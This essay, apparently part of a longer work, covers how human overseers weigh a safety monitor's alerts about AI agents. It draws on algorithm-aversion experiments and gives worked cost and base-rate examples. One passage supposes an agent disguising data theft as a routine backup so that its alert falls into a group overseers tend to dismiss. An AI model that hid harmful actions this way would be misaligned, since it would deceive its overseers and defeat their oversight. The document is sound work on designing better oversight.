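Some designers ask people to commit to a judgment before they see a machine's advice, so that they think for themselves. The order seems to matter. In the laboratory version of the test-score experiment, people who saw the model's forecast first made forecasts that differed from it by 8 percentiles on average. People who had to accept or reject the model unchanged made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, and theirs differed from it by 19 percentiles.

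That may be useful when the fear is over-reliance, but it could make discounting worse. Suppose an overseer begins with the base rate for all runs, 0.1%, and then sees an alert at 8%. To reach the 2% at which a pause pays, the overseer has to give the alert a weight of at least 0.24:

(2 − 0.1) / (8 − 0.1) = 0.24

In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, online workers typically gave an algorithm's advice more weight than this, but the national security professionals gave it less than usual. An overseer like them could write down an estimate of 0.1%, revise it part of the way towards 8% and still let the agent run.

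The company could use this step only for runs the monitor has not flagged. An overseer could judge a small random sample of runs before learning whether the monitor had flagged them, which would guard against relying too much on the absence of an alert. For alerts, delay has a further drawback, because the agent keeps working while the overseer forms an independent opinion.

### A record for similar cases

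Designers can report how accurate a system is overall or in cases like the present one. Behzad and colleagues compared these options with 272 US adults, who judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the other four saw predictions from an AI model that was right 80% of the time. Three of those four groups also saw a figure for the model's reliability.

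| What people saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Anyone who followed the AI every time would have scored 80%. Only the two groups with information about the particular case averaged higher, so they must have overruled the AI on some occasions when it was wrong.

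To work out the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's successes and failures. It grouped people by characteristics such as age and education, and the display showed how often the first model had been right about that group. The researchers also made sure that this figure made the AI look reliable in half of the cases it got wrong.

Their data therefore allow a direct check of both tests. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds of following the AI, compared with seeing the prediction alone. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

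| Information added | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure misleadingly high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing overall accuracy seems to have made people a little more willing to follow all advice, right or wrong, though the two increases for wrong predictions could be chance. Accurate information about the particular case made people follow good advice more and bad advice less. When that information was misleading, people followed bad advice more often than they would have with no information. The record for similar people looks slightly safer than the confidence figure, but that difference could also be chance.

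A company can apply the same idea to alerts. Suppose that 300 of last year's 1,089 alerts concerned backups, and that only one of those was real, compared with 89 of the other 789. Overall precision was 8.3%, but it was 0.3% for backup alerts, too low to justify a pause, and 11.3% for the rest, high enough to justify one. Letting the backups run would save $300,000 in pauses and cost $50,000 in damage.

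An agent that disguised data theft as a backup would fall into the reassuring group and could mislead the overseer, so the company should keep investigating some backup alerts at random. It also can't make the groups too narrow, because each needs enough alerts to show how often they are real. A record of 17 real alerts in 200 is informative, but 1 real alert in 12 is compatible with almost any rate the overseer might have guessed.

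### Single outcomes, summaries and comparisons

An overseer who has investigated twenty harmless alerts already has a track record for the monitor, but a poor one. When feedback comes one case at a time, the overseer sees a string of apparent failures and has to tally the results. A yearly summary also includes the 90 real dangers, most of which other people may have handled.

In a press release from the German science news service idw, Professor de Véricourt argues that people may override machines because they never learn to use them well, not just because they mistrust them. This can happen when people learn only from whether a machine's predictions were correct. For alerts, it is more useful to learn whether acting on them led to better results than ignoring them.

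However, a summary does not guarantee good decisions. The students in the chemical plant had practised with the alarm and knew its exact precision, but they did not work out what it implied. They acted on 38 of 68 plain alerts, although the best policy under their scoring was to ignore them all, since fewer than half were real.

A display could also show the machine's record beside the person's own. Many participants in the 2015 experiments still bet on their own forecasts after watching the model do better, but nobody had added up the results for them. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* cites work by Proeger and Meub in which financial incentives, repeated feedback and growing experience helped people judge their own abilities better.

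A company could show overseers how much money ignoring alerts saved and how much damage it allowed. Suppose overseers ignored 200 alerts over several months, and investigators later found that 17 were real. Ignoring the alerts saved $200,000 in pauses but allowed $850,000 of damage. These figures would show the average loss from ignoring alerts, which an individual overseer never sees. They could also frighten people into pausing agents at every alert, so the company should report needless pauses in the same way.

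A calibration table answers a different question, which is whether the monitor's stated risks match what happened. If the company's monitor gave a range of probabilities, last year's table might look like this:

| Stated risk | Average stated risk | Alerts | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5% | 3% | 700 | 22 | 3.1% |
| 5–15% | 8% | 260 | 21 | 8.1% |
| 15–50% | 30% | 100 | 29 | 29% |
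| Over 50% | 65% | 29 | 18 | 62% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the table might help. An overseer can see that most of the monitor's 8% alerts were harmless, in about the proportion that the stated risk implied. The table could also expose a bad monitor. If only 1% of the alerts with a stated risk of 8% turned out to be real, the overseer would have a clear reason to stop acting on them. Even with 260 alerts, though, the true rate for the second row could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%. No experiment described here gave people such a table for rare dangers, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

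### Building a record when danger is rare

The company in the example is lucky to have 90 real alerts a year to learn from. If 1 run in 10,000 were dangerous, it would have only nine and could hardly tell whether some groups of alerts were riskier than others.

Misses are even harder to count. The monitor passes nearly 99,000 runs a year as safe, and about ten of those are dangerous. Investigators who checked 10,000 of the passed runs at random would expect to find about one dangerous run. Pausing an agent can also hide whether an alert was right, because the agent may never take the action that would have shown it.

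When ignoring a correct alert could cause a very large loss, no realistic track record could show that ignoring alerts is safe. As a rule of thumb, after n harmless alerts and no dangerous ones, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. If a dangerous run would do $50 million of damage, a pause is worth its cost once the risk reaches 0.002%. To show that the risk was below that level, the company would need 150,000 harmless alerts in a row, which would take over 130 years at three alerts a day.

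Test cases with known answers can fill part of the gap. The company could run 100 simulated attacks and find that the monitor catches 90 of them. It can measure the false-positive rate from ordinary work, since nearly all of that is safe. But neither figure measures how often real attacks happen. If 1 run in 500 were an attack, 15% of alerts would be real. With the same error rates, only 1.8% would be real if 1 run in 5,000 were an attack, which is too few to justify a pause. Simulated attacks may also be easier to detect than real ones. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the same monitor did far better on one benchmark than on another.

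Tests can also keep overseers in practice. If the company mixed one simulated attack a day into the real alerts, about 31% of all alerts would call for action, up from 8.3%. If overseers match their response rate to the share of alerts that call for action, as most of Bliss's students did, they would act on about 31% of the real dangers instead of 8.3%.

Simulated attacks fail the second test because they would raise the response by about as much if the monitor's other alerts were worthless. Overseers might also start to assume that a frightening alert is only a drill. To limit both problems, the company could tell overseers that an attack was simulated as soon as they have responded, and keep the results out of the monitor's real track record.

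### Evidence that the system learns

If people distrust machines partly because they think machines cannot learn from mistakes, showing that a system improves should help. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this with 452 people, who made forecasts with advice from either a human or an algorithm. People relied on the two equally if they had not seen how either performed. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors relied on it less, unless they had also seen it improve.

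Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2023), in *How to Overcome Algorithm Aversion*, likewise traced people's reluctance to use algorithms to a belief that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Telling people that algorithms can do so reduced this reluctance. A label alone may be enough to reduce it. In five experiments with 1,167 people, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people made more use of an algorithm for financial and health decisions when it was labelled "learning".

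In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) had 905 people compare human and AI performance. The participants' preference for the human shrank a great deal when both the human and the AI had improved over time. This held for tattoo design, law, logistics and sales.

These results agree well with each other, and the study by Berger and colleagues comes closest to the overseer's situation because its participants saw errors first. But a company could easily add a label to a monitor that has not improved, and people would presumably follow that monitor more too. To pass the second test, the company would have to show that the monitor's record had really improved.

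Improvement takes a long time to demonstrate when real dangers are rare. Suppose precision rose from 7% to 9%. To have a good chance of telling this apart from luck, the company would need about 2,900 alerts from before the change and another 2,900 from after it, and each set would take more than two and a half years to collect. The company could show progress sooner by using test cases or by describing a specific repair, such as "the monitor now recognises the company's own backup servers". Overseers could verify that repair within days, since the false alarms about backups would stop.

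### Which interventions work on average

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person who received an intervention would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who did not about 56% of the time.

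The researchers divided the interventions into those that targeted the person, the algorithm or the setting in which people used it. Changes to the setting worked best, with an effect of 0.55, or about 65% on the same scale. Capogrosso and colleagues consider two approaches the most promising and recommend testing them further: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

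An average of 0.23 is modest, and it measures only the first test. Telling overseers that most of their colleagues find the monitor useful would work just as well for a bad monitor. It could also backfire in a team that has already lost patience, because the accurate figure would be low and based on the same run of harmless alerts that misled everyone. The company would do better to report the outcomes of past alerts than people's opinions of them.

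### An example alert

The most promising elements fit into a short message:

> **8% risk; 17 of the last 200 such alerts were real; pause, because a pause costs a fiftieth of the loss.**

At three alerts a day, the company could collect 200 in just over two months, or longer if "such alerts" means only one type. A record of 17 in 200 is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 13%, which is well above the 2% at which a pause becomes worthwhile. The overseer can therefore see that the recommendation is sound even if the 8% is not exact.

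The evidence for each part comes from different people doing different tasks:

| Part of the alert | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| "8% risk" | Students managing road salt and playing a game with tokens decided better with probabilities, but often ignored small ones | AI alerts at 8% in real work |
| "17 of the last 200 such alerts were real" | US adults guessing incomes used a record for similar cases well, except where it misled them | A record made up mostly of false alarms |
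| "Pause" | Students in the token game did well with a recommendation and a probability together | Experienced overseers whose pauses delay colleagues |
| "A pause costs a fiftieth of the loss" | Students who read how the salt advice followed from the costs did not clearly decide better | The same reason given with a probability at every alert |

The last part has the weakest support. But probabilities alone seem to encourage people to treat a figure like 8% as too low to act on, and reminding them of the costs when they decide might prevent that mistake, even though a general explanation beforehand did not.

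The same format can be used to recommend against a pause, as the second test requires. An alert might read "1% risk; 2 of the last 200 such alerts were real; let it run, because a pause costs more than it saves". This record is less decisive, because with 2 real alerts in 200 the true rate could still be above 2%. The company should therefore keep investigating a sample of these runs afterwards.

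A company could test the full message against a plain "8% risk" by showing overseers one or the other at random. If the plain version led to a pause half the time and the full one 65% of the time, about 170 alerts of each kind, nearly four months' worth in total, would probably be enough to detect the difference. The trial would need more alerts if a few overseers handled most of them, because each person's habits would affect many of the results. It should also include low-risk alerts that don't justify a pause, so that the company can tell whether the full message helps overseers choose better when to pause or just makes them pause more often.
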